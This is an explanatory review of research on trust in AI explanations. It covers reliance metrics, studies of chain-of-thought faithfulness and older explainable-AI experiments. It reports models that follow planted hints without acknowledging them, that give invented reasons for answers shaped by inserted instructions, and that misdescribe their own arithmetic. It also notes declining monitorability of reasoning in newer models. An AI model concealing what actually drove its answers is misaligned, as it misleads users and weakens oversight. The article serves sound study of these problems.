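# How People Trust and Rely on AI Explanations, and What Happens When the Explanations Are Wrong

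## What AI explanations are and how reliance on them is measured

AI explanations are texts that an AI system shows a person as the reasons for its answer. Chatbots built on large language models (programs that learn to produce text by training on huge amounts of it) now routinely supply them. Many show an account of their "thinking" before they reply, and nearly all will justify a reply if the user asks why. Researchers study how people read these explanations and whether reading them helps people accept right answers and reject wrong ones.

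*Watching AI Think* (Cox, Martin-Lise and colleagues, 2026) asked people to bring a personal problem to a chatbot. One participant had recently felt stressed by having too many tasks at once, worried about forgetting something, and wanted help staying calm and focused. Before the answer appeared, a pane showed the chatbot's thinking for five seconds. The stated aims were to give the user "a safe and supportive environment", validate the feeling of being overwhelmed, and offer guidance towards calm. The chatbot then advised breaking the tasks into smaller steps, keeping a priority list or a digital planner, and setting aside time for breaks. The participant could use the displayed thinking to help decide whether to follow this advice.

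The pane gave the participant little basis for that decision. Nothing in it bears on whether lists and smaller steps work for someone in this state. Cox and colleagues generated the advice with the same prompting in every version of the chatbot, including one that displayed no thinking, so the pane was a poor guide to where the advice came from. The participant could learn something from it about how the chatbot was going to treat them, but not whether its advice was any good.

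Research on AI explanations began before chatbots, with narrow systems that did one task reliably but in a way users could not follow. Explanations were meant to put a system's decision into terms people could understand. Palod, Biswas and Kambhampati (2026) argue in *Evaluating the False Trust Engendered by LLM Explanations* that language models have changed the problem. A language model produces readable reasons for any answer, with no guarantee that the answer is right or that the reasons had anything to do with how the model reached it.

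### The texts that chatbots show

A *reasoning trace* is the full intermediate text that a model generates before its answer. It improves results on problems that take many steps, such as writing proofs and fixing program bugs, because the model can try an approach, check it and drop it before answering. Few users would read the longest traces. OpenAI's *Reasoning models*, a guide for programmers written for the model GPT-5.5, gives a range of a few hundred to tens of thousands of tokens (a token is a word or a piece of one).

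A *reasoning summary* is a shortened version of the trace. A *post-hoc explanation* is a justification that a model writes for an existing answer, as when a user asks a chatbot why it gave a particular reply. A different model from the one that answered can write the explanation. Palod and colleagues, for example, had DeepSeek V3 write arguments for answers from DeepSeek R1. They also had V3 write *two-sided explanations*, which argue both for and against the answer.

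Here, *displayed reasoning* means any text that a product presents as the model's thinking, whether a trace or a summary. The pane in the opening case also counts, although it contained a statement of intentions and no steps. Cox and colleagues observe that commercial chatbots increasingly show such statements.

The big American companies mostly show summaries of their models' reasoning. In the Claude app, users can open a "Thinking" section above the reply to read one. Anthropic's guide for programmers, *Thinking*, says that a different model writes the summary and that no setting returns the raw text. On the newer models the guide covers, including Claude Fable 5.2 and Opus 5.5, programmers get no thinking text unless they ask for it. OpenAI also withholds the raw trace and gives programmers a summary on request. For ChatGPT, OpenAI's *How to handle the raw chain of thought in gpt-oss*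 (2025) describes a summary that a second model screens for harmful content. *Explaining Too Much?* (Fernandes, Buschek and colleagues, 2026) notes that users typically have to open a drop-down to see it. Google's *Gemini thinking* says that the programming interface returns only a summary of the Gemini models' reasoning, and that this summary is off by default.

DeepSeek, a Chinese developer, returns the trace itself in a field next to the answer, according to *Thinking Mode*, the guide to its programming interface. Anthropic did much the same when it first let people see Claude's thinking, in 2025. It showed the text "in raw form" and gave trust as one of its reasons, saying that people who could watch the process would find answers easier to understand and check. Claude 3.7 Sonnet returned the full text, but the Claude 4 models return a summary, according to Amazon Web Services' *Differences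 in thinking across model versions*.

OpenAI says it withholds the trace because the text may contain harmful material or instructions that a developer meant to keep private. But showing a summary instead weakens the case for using the display to check a model's reasoning. Anthropic's help page for ordinary users, *Change the model, effort, and thinking settings*, still recommends the "Thinking" section for verifying how Claude reached its conclusion. A user who follows that advice is reading one model's summary of another model's text and can't find out what the summary left out. Outsiders also can't easily tell a summary from a post-hoc explanation. Palod and colleagues write only that the companies show "what seems like" a summary of the trace.

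Summaries can also contain a good deal that is not reasoning. OpenAI's guide gives a sample summary for a question asking what the capital of France is. The summary is about 75 words long, and the answer that follows it is six. It is written in the first person and includes the idea of adding a hint of the city's charm.

Users have to click to open the reasoning section, but an experiment that shows the reasoning to every participant measures its effect on people who see it. The effect across a product's whole user base would be smaller if many users never open the section, and those who do may not be typical.

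### Ways an explanation can be inaccurate

People call an explanation "wrong" for largely unrelated reasons, which a simple arithmetic example can help distinguish. Anthropic's guide for programmers includes a sample in which Claude finds the greatest common divisor of 1071 and 462, the largest number that divides both. The displayed thinking uses Euclid's method, which divides the larger number by the smaller, then the smaller by the remainder, and so on until the remainder is zero.

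- 1071 = 2 × 462 + 147
- 462 = 3 × 147 + 21
- 147 = 7 × 21 + 0

The answer is the last divisor, 21, and everything here is correct. Now change it.

**The explanation supports a wrong answer.** Suppose the text stopped after the first line and gave 147 as the answer. The method is real and the line is true, so a reader who does not remember when to stop has no reason to object, and anyone who acts on the answer is worse off.

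**The explanation contains a false step but reaches a right answer.** Suppose the second line read 462 = 4 × 147 + 21. The line is false, since 4 × 147 is 588, but the remainder and the answer are still 21. The error doesn't harm someone who only wants the number, but it does harm someone who is learning the method or will reuse the false line elsewhere. Similarly, a chatbot might rightly tell a person to see a doctor but wrongly explain what their medication does. If the person remembers that explanation, it can affect the next decision they make without the chatbot.

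**The explanation is plausible but did not produce the answer.** Suppose all three lines were as Anthropic prints them, but the user had mentioned that a colleague got 21, and the model took its answer from that remark. Every statement in the explanation would be true, but it would still be a false account of where the answer came from. If the colleague had been wrong, the model might have produced equally plausible steps to the wrong number. The explanation lacks *faithfulness*, the technical term for the degree to which displayed reasoning reflects what actually produced the answer.

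A careful reader can in principle find the first two faults by checking the text against the facts, but not the third, because the evidence for it is not in the text. Researchers have to test for it by experimenting on the model, and those who have done so report that traces are not always faithful.

These faults can also occur together or separately. A trace may faithfully record the mistake that led to a wrong answer, which makes it a good explanation of that answer and useful to anyone able to spot the mistake. An unfaithful explanation may still be sound throughout, and a person who checks it and accepts the answer on its merits has done nothing wrong. So a finding that displayed reasoning is unfaithful does not by itself show that it misleads people about answers. Fernandes and colleagues deliberately set faithfulness aside to study how a trace affects its reader, whether or not it matches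 the model's computation, and they treat unfaithfulness as an additional risk.

### Trust and reliance

*Trust* is a person's attitude towards the system. Researchers usually measure it with a questionnaire, on which people rate how much they agree with statements about the system. *Reliance* is whether the person accepts, changes or rejects the system's answer. Accepting a wrong answer is *over-reliance*, and rejecting a right one is *under-reliance*. *Calibrated reliance* means accepting right answers and rejecting wrong ones.

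Trust and reliance may often go together, but they can differ for several reasons. A trust questionnaire typically comes once, at the end, and asks about the system as a whole, whereas people decide whether to rely on the system one answer at a time. Two people can give the same rating even if one accepted the correct half of the answers and the other accepted the incorrect half. Reliance also depends on circumstances. A person who cannot check the advice or ask anyone else may follow it without trusting it much, and a person who already knows the answer has no need to rely on a system they trust completely.

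Ratings also reflect how pleasant the system is to use. In the study by Fernandes and colleagues, people who saw reasoning summaries gave higher trust ratings than people who saw only answers, but they solved no more problems. People also have nothing at stake when they give a rating, whereas researchers can pay them for correct judgements, as Palod and colleagues did by giving participants 25 cents for each answer they judged correctly.

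Questionnaires are still useful, even though a trust score cannot show whether the trust was deserved. If the question is whether someone will return to a chatbot, or tell it something painful, their attitude may be exactly what matters.

Behaviour also needs interpreting, and studies record different behaviours. Palod and colleagues ask people to judge whether the AI's answer is correct, but a person may think an answer is probably right and still not act on it if a mistake would have serious consequences. Fernandes and colleagues have people submit their own answer to each problem after consulting the chatbot, which is closer to ordinary use but mixes reliance with the person's own skill. Both approaches need an answer key, which often doesn't exist for requests for help with guilt or stress, so Cox and colleagues measured how empathic, warm and competent the chatbot seemed. Research on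 emotional support therefore relies more on ratings than research on exam questions does, even though emotional support is where people can least easily check what they read.

### The measures, worked through on 100 answers

Take 100 answers from a chatbot, of which 60 are right and 40 wrong. A user who sees the answers alone accepts 54 of the right ones and 28 of the wrong ones. With explanations added, the same user accepts 57 right ones and 34 wrong ones. (In a real experiment these would usually be two groups of people. The group that sees answers without reasons is the *answer-only condition*, and without it nobody could say what the explanations had changed.)

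| Measure | Formula | Answers alone | With explanations |
|---|---|---|---|
| Acceptance of right answers | right answers accepted ÷ all right answers | 54/60 = 90% | 57/60 = 95% |
| Acceptance of wrong answers | wrong answers accepted ÷ all wrong answers | 28/40 = 70% | 34/40 = 85% |
| False trust | wrong answers accepted ÷ all answers accepted | 28/82 = 34% | 34/91 = 37% |
| Accuracy of judgement | (right accepted + wrong rejected) ÷ all answers | (54 + 12)/100 = 66% | (57 + 6)/100 = 63% |

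With explanations, under-reliance (first row) halved from 10% to 5%, but over-reliance (second row) rose by more, so the first row alone doesn't show whether explanations help. Palod and colleagues use *false trust* to mean the share of accepted answers that are wrong. The name is a little misleading, since the figure comes from people's verdicts rather than a trust questionnaire.

With answers alone, the user rejected 18 answers, of which 6 were right and 12 were wrong. With explanations, the user accepted 9 more answers, 3 right and 6 wrong. Tossing a coin to decide whether to accept each of the 18 rejected answers would, on average, have produced the same result. The explanations persuaded without informing, because they made the user more likely to accept answers but no better at choosing which ones to accept.

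An informative explanation would improve *discrimination*, the ability to tell right answers from wrong ones. If the user had accepted 57 right answers and only 22 wrong ones, false trust would have dropped to 28% and accuracy would have risen to 75%. The sign to look for is higher acceptance of right answers and lower acceptance of wrong ones. When acceptance rises for both, the first explanation to consider is that the user has become more willing to accept answers in general.

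Accuracy of judgement can hide such a shift, because it depends on how often the chatbot is right. If the user's acceptance rates stay as they are in the table but 90 of the 100 answers are right, accuracy now rises with explanations, from 84% to 87%, although the user has become no better at telling good answers from bad and accepts 85% of the wrong ones. At these rates, explanations leave accuracy unchanged when the chatbot is right 75% of the time. Above that, accepting more answers raises accuracy, whatever the user's reason for accepting them. False trust still rises, but only from 8% to 9%, which is easy to overlook.

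For this reason, researchers tend to pick questions on which the AI does badly. Palod and colleagues showed each participant four right answers and four wrong ones, and Fernandes and colleagues chose ten problems, of which their models solved five. This makes over-reliance visible, but it also means that the accuracy figures from such experiments do not carry over to a product that is right nine times in ten. The two acceptance rates are more likely to carry over, though they may also shift, since people who see few errors have less reason to watch for them.

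False trust has a weakness of its own. A user who accepts a single answer, the one they are surest of, will probably score zero, and will have thrown away nearly everything the chatbot had to offer. So the figure needs the first row of the table next to it. Some papers combine the two. They call acceptance of right answers *recall*, and they call the share of accepted answers that are right *precision*, which is 100% minus false trust. Palod and colleagues report a score named F₀.₅, which weights precision more heavily on the view that accepting a wrong answer costs more than rejecting a right one:

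F₀.₅ = 1.25 × precision × recall ÷ (0.25 × precision + recall)

In the example it falls from 0.70 to 0.67. How much worse one error is than the other depends on the decision, and 0.5 is a convention.

When a question has more than two possible answers, a user who rejects a wrong answer must still find the right one. *Error recovery* is the share of the model's wrong answers that a person replaces with the right one. The table doesn't report error recovery, but we can work out its maximum from the table because users replace only answers they have rejected. With answers alone, the user rejected 12 of the 40 wrong answers, so error recovery could be at most 30%. With explanations, it could be at most 15%.

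### Confidence

People can be more or less sure about an answer they accept or reject, so many experiments also ask participants how confident they are that an answer is correct, on a scale from 0 to 100%. Someone is well *calibrated* if, for example, about 80% of the answers they call 80% certain turn out to be right. The simplest check is calibration bias, which is average confidence minus the percentage of answers that are correct, so a positive number means overconfidence.

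The Brier score is calculated for each answer separately and then averaged. For an answer given with confidence c, between 0 and 1, the score is (c − y)², where y is 1 if the answer was right and 0 if it was wrong. Lower scores are better.

Suppose two people each answer four questions, and both get three right and one wrong. The first says 75% every time. The second says 90% for each of the three right answers and 30% for the wrong one. Both average 75% confidence and 75% correct, so both have a calibration bias of zero. Their Brier scores are very different:

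- first person: (3 × 0.25² + 0.75²) ÷ 4 = 0.19
- second person: (3 × 0.10² + 0.30²) ÷ 4 = 0.03

The first person knows how well they do overall but not which answer was wrong, which is little help in deciding whether to act on a particular piece of advice. Someone who says 50% to everything scores 0.25 without reading the questions. Participants in Fernandes and colleagues' experiment did worse than that on average, with or without displayed reasoning.

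Because the Brier score mixes calibration with discrimination, Fernandes and colleagues also report discrimination separately. One measure is a person's average confidence when right minus their average confidence when wrong, which is zero for the first person above and 60 percentage points for the second. Another, called AUROC, is the probability that a randomly chosen right answer got a higher confidence rating than a randomly chosen wrong one, with ties counting as half. Ratings no better than chance score 0.5, and perfect discrimination scores 1. With only ten problems per person, both measures are imprecise for any individual, and they left out the more refined estimates that psychologists use because those need far more answers from each participant.

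## Tests of whether displayed reasoning matches how the answer was produced

To test whether reasoning is faithful, researchers change something that affects the model's answer, then check whether the reasoning reflects the change. They usually call this reasoning a *chain of thought*, or CoT.

### The hint test

The commonest experiment adds a hint to a multiple-choice question. Young (2026), in *Lie to Me*, ran it like this:

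1. Ask the model the question and record its answer.
2. Ask again with a hint that points to one of the wrong options, such as a sentence reporting that a Stanford professor favours it.
3. Keep the cases in which the model switched to the hinted option. Only the hint changed, so the hint presumably caused the switch.
4. Check whether the reasoning acknowledges the hint. The faithfulness rate is the share of switched answers for which it does.

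The idea of testing reasoning with hints comes from *Language Models Don't Always Say What They Think* (Turpin and colleagues, 2023). One hint was the order of the answer options. The researchers put worked examples before the question and ordered the options in each so that the right answer was always in the same position, say B. *Chain-of-Thought Is Not Explainability* (Barez, Wu and colleagues, 2025) reports that GPT-3.5 and Claude 1.0 then often picked B on the new question too. Accuracy fell by as much as 36% on a suite of tasks, and the models justified the wrong answers in their written reasoning without ever mentioning the ordering. The forum post *The case for CoT unfaithfulness is overstated* explains that this rules out the simple picture in which the question produces the reasoning and the reasoning alone produces the answer.

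Anthropic's *Reasoning Models Don't Always Say What They Think* (Chen and colleagues, 2025) applied the test to models trained to write long traces. It used six types of hint on questions from two standard exams, one covering many academic subjects and one in graduate-level science. Young reports that when a hint changed the model's answer, Claude 3.7 Sonnet acknowledged the hint 25% of the time and DeepSeek-R1 39%. Traces that omitted the hint tended to be longer than those that mentioned it, so a trace's length did not show that it was complete.

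### Results on newer models

Young tested 12 models that anyone can download, on 498 questions from the same two exams. The faithfulness rate was 69.7% overall and ranged from 39.7% for ByteDance's Seed-1.6-Flash to 89.9% for DeepSeek-V3.2-Speciale. Bigger models did not reliably do better. The type of hint made a large difference:

| What the hint told the model | Switched answers whose reasoning acknowledged it |
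|---|---|
| It gave this answer in an earlier conversation | 35.5% |
| A Stanford professor believes this answer | 53.9% |
| A data tag lists this as the answer | 69.9% |
| The automatic grader expects this answer | 77.7% |
| Someone got this answer by unauthorised access to the key | 79.4% |

This is the opposite of what ordinary users need, because they seldom paste a stolen answer key into a chat but do mention what an expert or the chatbot told them earlier.

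All five hints pointed to wrong answers. They changed the answer in about 34% of runs, and in about 30% of those the reasoning did not acknowledge the hint. In roughly one run in ten, then, a reader of the traces would have seen a wrong answer with reasoning that did not mention the hint behind it. This rate applies to tests with planted hints and is not an estimate for everyday use.

The rates depend heavily on how the traces are scored. DeepSeek-R1 scored 74.8% in Young's test, against 39% in Anthropic's. Young suggests that more explicit hints, changes to the model and a broader idea of acknowledgement could all have contributed to the difference. In a companion paper, *Measuring Faithfulness Depends on How You Measure* (2026), Young scored the same answers in different ways. A procedure that began with a keyword search ranked Qwen3.5-27B first of the 12 models, while a language model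 judge ranked it seventh. On the professor hint, 883 traces passed the keyword procedure and failed with the judge, and only 2 did the reverse. A trace can mention the professor and then argue from something else, and scoring methods differ on whether that counts. Rates from different studies are therefore hard to compare.

For *Hint based CoT faithfulness evals still mostly work* (2026), the AI safety organisation Redwood Research tested whether thirty models, including Claude Fable 5, GPT-5.6 and several Gemini models, followed wrong hints and mentioned them in their reasoning. Anthropic had written in its safety reports that some recent Claude models seldom used such hints, which made the test uninformative. Redwood found that all thirty models still followed some of them. The newest GPT-5.6 models followed them comparatively often and rarely mentioned them, although the older GPT-5 had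 been fairly faithful.

Redwood could read only summaries of the reasoning from the GPT and Gemini models and the newest Claude models. If a summary didn't mention the hint, the full trace may still have mentioned it. That matters for judging the model, but not for a user, who sees only the summary.

In Redwood's tests, all thirty models acknowledged wrong hints more often than right ones, with a median gap of 34 percentage points. The gap was still 19 points after Redwood removed questions that a model sometimes got right without help. This is mildly reassuring, because omissions were more common where the hint had led to a right answer, and there they do less harm. Redwood is about 85% confident in its basic conclusions. Its doubt comes partly from being unable to reproduce Anthropic's figures for DeepSeek-R1.

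### What the final answer leaves out

Young also searched traces and final answers separately for words connected with the hint, and found them in about 87.5% of traces but 28.6% of answers. For GPT-OSS-120B, a downloadable model from OpenAI, the figures were 93.0% and 0.0%. *Why Models Know But Don't Say* (2026) analysed the same runs and found that in 55.4% of hint-driven cases the hint appeared in the trace but not in the answer.

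Young takes the gap as a sign that models suppress the information. A more mundane explanation is that the prompt asked the model to select an option, not to list its sources. Either way, someone who reads only the answer doesn't learn about the hint.

A user could also ask the chatbot why it answered as it did. Hao, Chen and colleagues (2026) tested how well that works in *Reasoning Traces Shape Outputs but Models Won't Say So*. They wrote 50 requests whose answers would predictably include a certain item. For example, a list of the five greatest scientists of the 20th century almost always includes Einstein. They inserted an instruction to avoid Einstein into the model's reasoning trace and let the model continue. Some instructions came with an absurd reason (hatred of humans) and others with a respectable one (pseudo-scientific groups had co-opted his name). They then asked the model why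 it had not mentioned Einstein.

All three models normally included the expected item in more than 99% of answers. With the inserted sentence, the two Qwen models included it in 7% to 14% of answers, and DeepSeek-R1 in 26% or 44%, depending on the reason. This is good evidence that a trace can affect the answer.

The models seldom mentioned the inserted reason in their explanations when it was absurd. Qwen3-8B gave it in 1.0% of replies, DeepSeek-R1 in 5.1% and Qwen3-235B in 17.9%. When the reason was respectable, the rates rose to 14.2%, 35.3% and 70.9% respectively. When they left out the inserted reason, the models gave an unrelated one, such as wanting a diversity of fields.

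Some of these rates may be too low because Hao and colleagues seem to have asked why Einstein was missing even when he was on the list. They report 30,000 follow-up questions, the same as the number of altered runs. DeepSeek-R1 kept the expected item in 44% of the runs with a respectable reason. If the total includes those runs, its rate for respectable reasons could be as high as 63% among answers that changed. The same correction would raise its rate for absurd reasons only from 5% to 7%.

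A user who opened the trace would have seen the sentence about Einstein, but a user who asked for an explanation would usually have got a different account. On this evidence, the trace is the better place to look for how the answer was produced, although most commercial products don't show it.

### Correct traces and correct answers

In *Interpretable Traces, Unexpected Outcomes*, Bhambri, Biswas and Kambhampati (2026) examined whether a correct reasoning trace signals a correct answer, using questions whose steps a computer could check. One type of question listed a person's jobs with dates and asked where else the person had worked while employed at a certain university. The model had to identify the time relation and then pick out the matching fact. The researchers trained some copies of small models on correct steps and others on deliberately wrong steps, always followed by the right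 answer.

On the job questions, Qwen3-1.7B got 53% right after training on correct reasoning traces and 64% after training on wrong ones. On a set of real search queries, training on correct traces gave the better result, 26% to 20%. A larger model, Llama-3.1-8B, also did slightly better on the job questions with correct traces. The researchers report that correct traces led to correct answers on only 28% of test problems. On a set of simple reading puzzles, about 72% of outputs combined a right answer with a faulty trace.

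These were small models, and the researchers had trained some of them to produce faulty steps. The experiment shows that a model's displayed reasoning can have very little to do with its answer, but it does not show how closely the two are related in a commercial chatbot.

Bhambri and colleagues also asked 100 people to rate traces for the job questions on a scale from 1 to 5. They split the people into four groups of 25 and showed each group five examples of one type of text.

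| Text shown | "Helped me understand why" | Mental demand |
|---|---|---|
| Raw DeepSeek R1 trace | 3.31 | 4.65 |
| Summary of that trace | 4.53 | 2.87 |
| Post-hoc explanation | 4.29 | 2.92 |
| Correct two-step trace | 4.86 | 2.31 |

Raw traces also scored worst on readers' effort and frustration, but models trained on them gave the most accurate answers in all but one case.

The ratings suggest why companies might prefer to show summaries, but they don't measure whether summaries give people a more accurate understanding of the model's reasoning. Participants rated whether the text had helped them understand why the model reached its conclusion, but they had no way to find out the real reason, so a clear but invented account could have scored just as well.

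### Whether a trace counts as an explanation

Barez and colleagues argue that a chain of thought is not an adequate explanation of a model's answer unless someone has verified it by other means. They say the reasoning in a faithful explanation must be sound, have a causal effect on the answer, and disclose all the relevant causes. A chain of thought that omits a hint that determined the answer fails the last requirement.

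Researchers have also found failures that involve no hint. In one trace, the model calculates the long side of a triangle as 16, then uses the correct value, 13, in the next step without mentioning the change. It must have got 13 in a way the text doesn't show. In another case, researchers traced what happened inside Claude 3.5 Haiku when it added 36 and 59. The model combined a rough lookup, of the form "something near 36 plus something near 60", with other features that calculated the sum. When asked how it got the answer, it described the school method of carrying digits.

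Barez and colleagues think the gap between a model's displayed reasoning and its computation may come from the model's design. A model runs many computations in parallel, and several may lead to the same answer, but text presents steps in sequence and usually describes only one route. If they are right, better training may narrow the gap without closing it. They would keep reasoning traces as a means of communication, but want developers to test whether changing a step changes the answer.

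They also discuss the defence that a reader can still use an unfaithful trace. If a model copied a diagnosis from similar cases and justified it with textbook medicine, a doctor could use the justification to check the diagnosis. They reply that relying on unfaithful traces invites too much trust where the stakes are high and can hide biases. The defence is also weaker for a patient, who usually can't check the justification.

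Zaman and Srivastava (2025), in *Is Chain-of-Thought Really Not Explainability?*, object to judging a trace unfaithful because it omits a hint. They argue that such a trace is incomplete, but that what it does contain may still have shaped the answer. To check, they took traces that a model had written after seeing the professor hint but that never mentioned it. They gave the model each trace with the original question, without the hint. The probability of the hinted answer rose in all three small models they tested, so the traces had carried some of the hint's influence.

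They also had the models write many traces for each question. With the professor hint, the chance that at least one of 16 traces mentioned it was close to 90% for one model and below 50% for the other two. Extra attempts made little difference for hints hidden in data tags or visual marks. Only 36% of the traces that their automatic judge flagged as mentioning a hint actually did, though they report that their findings on omitted hints held up under a stricter check.

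The result with 16 traces is little help to a user, who sees only one. If each trace has probability *p* of mentioning the hint, the chance that at least one of *k* traces mentions it is 1 − (1 − *p*)ᵏ. When *p* is 10%, that chance is 81% for 16 traces but 10% for the single trace a user reads.

The evaluation organisation METR offers a stronger reply in *CoT May Be Highly Informative Despite "Unfaithfulness"* (2025). The hints METR reused from Anthropic's test were simple enough for a model to use without writing anything down. METR wrote harder clues for maths problems that the models could not otherwise solve. In one, an email exchange gave the target answer as the solution to a brainteaser plus four. In 21,272 traces where the models needed written reasoning to use the clue, METR found only three that plausibly left out both the steps and any mention of the clue.

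METR's standard was looser than the hint test's, because a trace that showed the steps passed even if it never acknowledged the clue. METR also used an unusual prompt to get the models to use the clues. But an earlier experiment supports the idea that traces matter more on harder tasks. Lanham and colleagues (2023) cut or corrupted a model's reasoning before it answered. According to Amii's *Unreliable narrators* (2026), accuracy dropped sharply on difficult tests but hardly changed on easy ones, even when the researchers removed all of the reasoning. A reader is therefore likely to learn more from the trace of a long calculation than from the trace for a question the model could have answered at once. Requests for everyday advice may often be questions of the second kind, though none of these studies tested them.

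Newer models need written reasoning for fewer tasks. *Transparency Disclosures for Chain-of-Thought Monitorability* (Davies and Bearman, 2026) cites OpenAI's report that the set of tasks GPT-6 Astra can complete without a chain of thought "is greatly expanded". OpenAI also reported a substantial fall in how well the model's reasoning can be monitored. METR's figure comes from models released in 2025, so it may be too optimistic for current ones.

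None of these tests measures how readers respond. Researchers count a trace as faithful if it mentions that a Stanford professor favoured option B, but that mention might make B more convincing to a reader, even when B is wrong. Another reader might realise from it that the model relied on the professor's opinion instead of working out the answer, and someone who skips the trace would not be affected by it.

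## Theories of why explanations help or mislead, and the experiments that first tested them

The early experiments on AI explanations used systems that classified reviews, assessed meals or solved mazes. Current studies of chatbots take most of their hypotheses from this work.

### The hope that explanations would expose errors

The original hope was that explanations would help people catch a system's mistakes, because people would distrust an answer if the reasons for it made no sense. This sometimes happens. *Does the Whole Exceed its Parts?* (Bansal, Wu and colleagues, 2020) mentions a medical model whose explanations led experts to suspect it had learned a false pattern, that a history of asthma lowers the risk of dying from pneumonia. But those experts were examining the model as a whole, not deciding whether to accept a single answer.

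Many early experiments seemed to show that explanations help, because people made better decisions with explained advice than alone. Bansal and colleagues noticed that the AI in these experiments was far more accurate than the people. In one study of fake hotel reviews, people scored 51% alone and 75% with the AI, but the AI alone scored 87%. Anything that got people to accept more of the AI's answers, including a bad explanation, would have raised their score.

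They therefore recruited 1,626 people for tasks that people and the AI did about equally well. Participants judged whether beer or book reviews were positive (the AI was right 84% of the time) or answered questions from the American law school admission test (65%). The comparison group saw the AI's answer and its confidence. Other groups also saw explanations, which were highlighted phrases in the reviews and short written arguments for the law school questions.

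On beer reviews, people scored 82% alone, 89% when shown the AI's answer and confidence, and 88% when highlights explained the answer. Explanations did not significantly raise accuracy on any of the tasks. On beer reviews and law school questions, explaining the AI's answer made people more accurate when the AI was right and less accurate when it was wrong, and these effects roughly cancelled out. When a researcher improved the explanations by choosing the highlights by hand, more people called the AI useful, but their accuracy did not rise significantly.

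Book reviews were an exception, where explaining the answer raised accuracy by 5% when the AI was wrong. Bansal and colleagues suggest that most people could spot the AI's mistakes on these reviews and so learned to rely on it less. Participants found out after every review whether they had been right, but chatbot users often don't get this feedback.

Later work supports the main finding. In *Evaluating the Influences of Explanation Style on Human-AI Reliance*, Casolin, Salim and Newell (2024) asked 274 people to identify birds in photographs, both before and after seeing an AI's answer. This let them separate people who gave up a right answer after seeing the AI's from people who were already wrong. When the AI was wrong, people who saw only its answer kept their own right answer 88.8% of the time, compared with 72.7% for people who also saw similar photographs with the important parts highlighted.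 When the AI was right and they were wrong, people who saw these explanations switched to its answer somewhat more often (50.4% against 41.1%), but not by enough to make up for the loss.

### Why ratings and artificial tasks mislead researchers

Researchers had often tested explanations without measuring how they affected people's decisions. Some asked people how much they trusted the system. Others set an artificial task, such as using the explanation to predict what the AI would decide. *Proxy Tasks and Subjective Measures Can Be Misleading in Evaluating Explainable AI* (Buçinca, Lin and colleagues, 2020) showed that both methods can favour the wrong design.

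Their simulated AI judged from photographs of meals whether fat made up more than a certain share of the nutrients, and it was right 75% of the time. One kind of explanation showed four similar meals, and the other listed the ingredients the AI had recognised. In the artificial task, 183 people predicted the AI's verdict. In the real task, 102 people made the judgement themselves, and 65 of them saw both kinds of explanation.

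| | Similar meals | List of ingredients |
|---|---|---|
| Trust in the artificial task (1 to 5) | 3.55 | 3.40 |
| Trust when making real decisions (1 to 5) | 3.44 | 3.68 |
| Right decisions when the AI was right | 78% | 81% |
| Right decisions when the AI was wrong | 63% | 48% |

The question had only two possible answers, so anyone who answered wrongly when the AI was wrong had accepted the AI's answer. People did this 37% of the time when they saw similar meals and 52% of the time when they saw ingredients. A company that chose between the two explanations using trust ratings from real use would have picked the ingredients, which led to more over-reliance.

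Buçinca and colleagues suspect that the ingredient lists took more thought than the similar meals. They think people liked the lists less in the artificial task because they had to work through them, but could skip that work and accept the answer when making real decisions. In a follow-up, 11 people made the same decisions while thinking aloud, and 8 preferred the similar meals, much as in the artificial task. Studies like Bhambri and colleagues', which make participants read and rate a model's reasoning, may therefore overstate how carefully people read it in ordinary use.

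Explanations raised overall accuracy in this experiment from 68% to 74%. But people scored only 46% without the AI, so the comparison was lopsided in the way Bansal and colleagues had warned about.

Later work supports the warning about ratings. In an experiment by Fernandes and colleagues, for example, reasoning summaries raised trust but not scores. There is less support for the apparent advantage of showing examples. In Casolin and colleagues' experiment, people who saw similar photographs gave up more right answers than those who saw only the AI's answer.

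### Explanations as a signal of competence

One account of why an explanation can make people accept a wrong answer is that they treat the mere presence of a reason as a sign of competence. This account draws on a 1978 experiment in which the psychologist Ellen Langer and colleagues asked people at a library copier to let them go first. When the request was small, 60% agreed without a reason, 94% agreed when the researcher claimed to be in a rush, and 93% agreed when the researcher said only that they had to make copies, which is not a reason to go first.

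Eiband, Buschek and colleagues (2019), in *The Impact of Placebic Explanations on Trust in Intelligent Systems*, ran a similar experiment with a mock diet app. Thirty people planned meals for an imaginary mother who wanted to lose weight and disliked salad. Ten saw no explanations, ten saw real ones about calories and nutrients, and ten saw empty ones, such as a statement that the app needed her details "because they are necessary for the algorithm". Only two people in the group without explanations agreed that they trusted the algorithm and its recommendations, compared with nine who saw empty explanations and ten who saw real ones. When the app recommended a salad for lunch, nobody in the group without explanations chose it, but four people in each of the other groups did.

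Each group had ten people, so these results are only suggestive. The empty explanations also contained a promise that the recommended meal would give the best result. The four people in that group who chose the salad said they wanted the best result for the mother, so the promise may have swayed them more than the empty reasons did.

Later evidence on whether explanations raise trust is mixed. *Explanation format does not matter; but explanations do* (2025) found that trust scores for software that searches for good settings rose with all three explanation formats tested. But in *Contrastive explanations of BDI agents* (2026), full explanations lowered trust compared with none, possibly because they were too long or complex. In *How model accuracy and explanation fidelity influence user trust* (2019), neither real nor random explanations raised trust, and people distrusted a very inaccurate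 system whatever explanation came with it.

Poor explanations can backfire. *The Effects of Meaningful and Meaningless Explanations on Trust* (Nourani, Kabir and colleagues, 2019) found that people underestimated a system's accuracy when its explanations made little sense to them. In *My, my, how can I resist you?* (Spillner, Ringe and colleagues), people judged whether songs had won or lost the Eurovision Song Contest. Fewer people followed the AI when it gave bogus reasons than when it gave none.

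The signal account therefore seems to need the condition that an explanation's presence matters little unless the explanation looks competent to the reader. Chatbot explanations easily meet this condition because even the wrong ones are usually well written.

### Fluent text and the feeling of understanding

A related theory is that the effect comes from how easy the text is to read. Fluent text makes readers feel they have understood something, and they take that feeling as evidence that the answer is right.

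The diet app results hint at this. Eight of the ten people who saw empty explanations, which contained nothing to understand, felt they had understood how the algorithm processed the data, compared with six who saw real explanations and two who saw none. In Bhambri and colleagues' experiment, readers also felt that summaries helped them understand the model far more than raw traces did. Neither experiment changed the fluency of a text while keeping its content the same, so other differences could explain both results. Fernandes and colleagues later examined fluency with a mediation analysis, a statistical method for estimating how much of one factor's effect occurs through another.

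Text can be convincing without being true. In *AI can effectively promote conspiracies unless it is truth constrained* (Costello, Pelrine and colleagues, 2026), 3,996 Americans talked with a language model about a conspiracy theory they were unsure of. The researchers instructed the model to argue either for the theory or against it. The model could shift people's beliefs substantially in both directions, with no consistent advantage for the truth, and people rated it as more informative when it argued for the conspiracy. However, arguments against the theories produced more of the large changes in belief, and later corrections reversed the effect of the false arguments.

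But the model generated both the claims and the wording of its arguments for a conspiracy theory, so the experiment can't show how much of the persuasion came from fluency. The fluency account remains plausible, but these studies don't isolate the effect of fluency.

### The cost of checking

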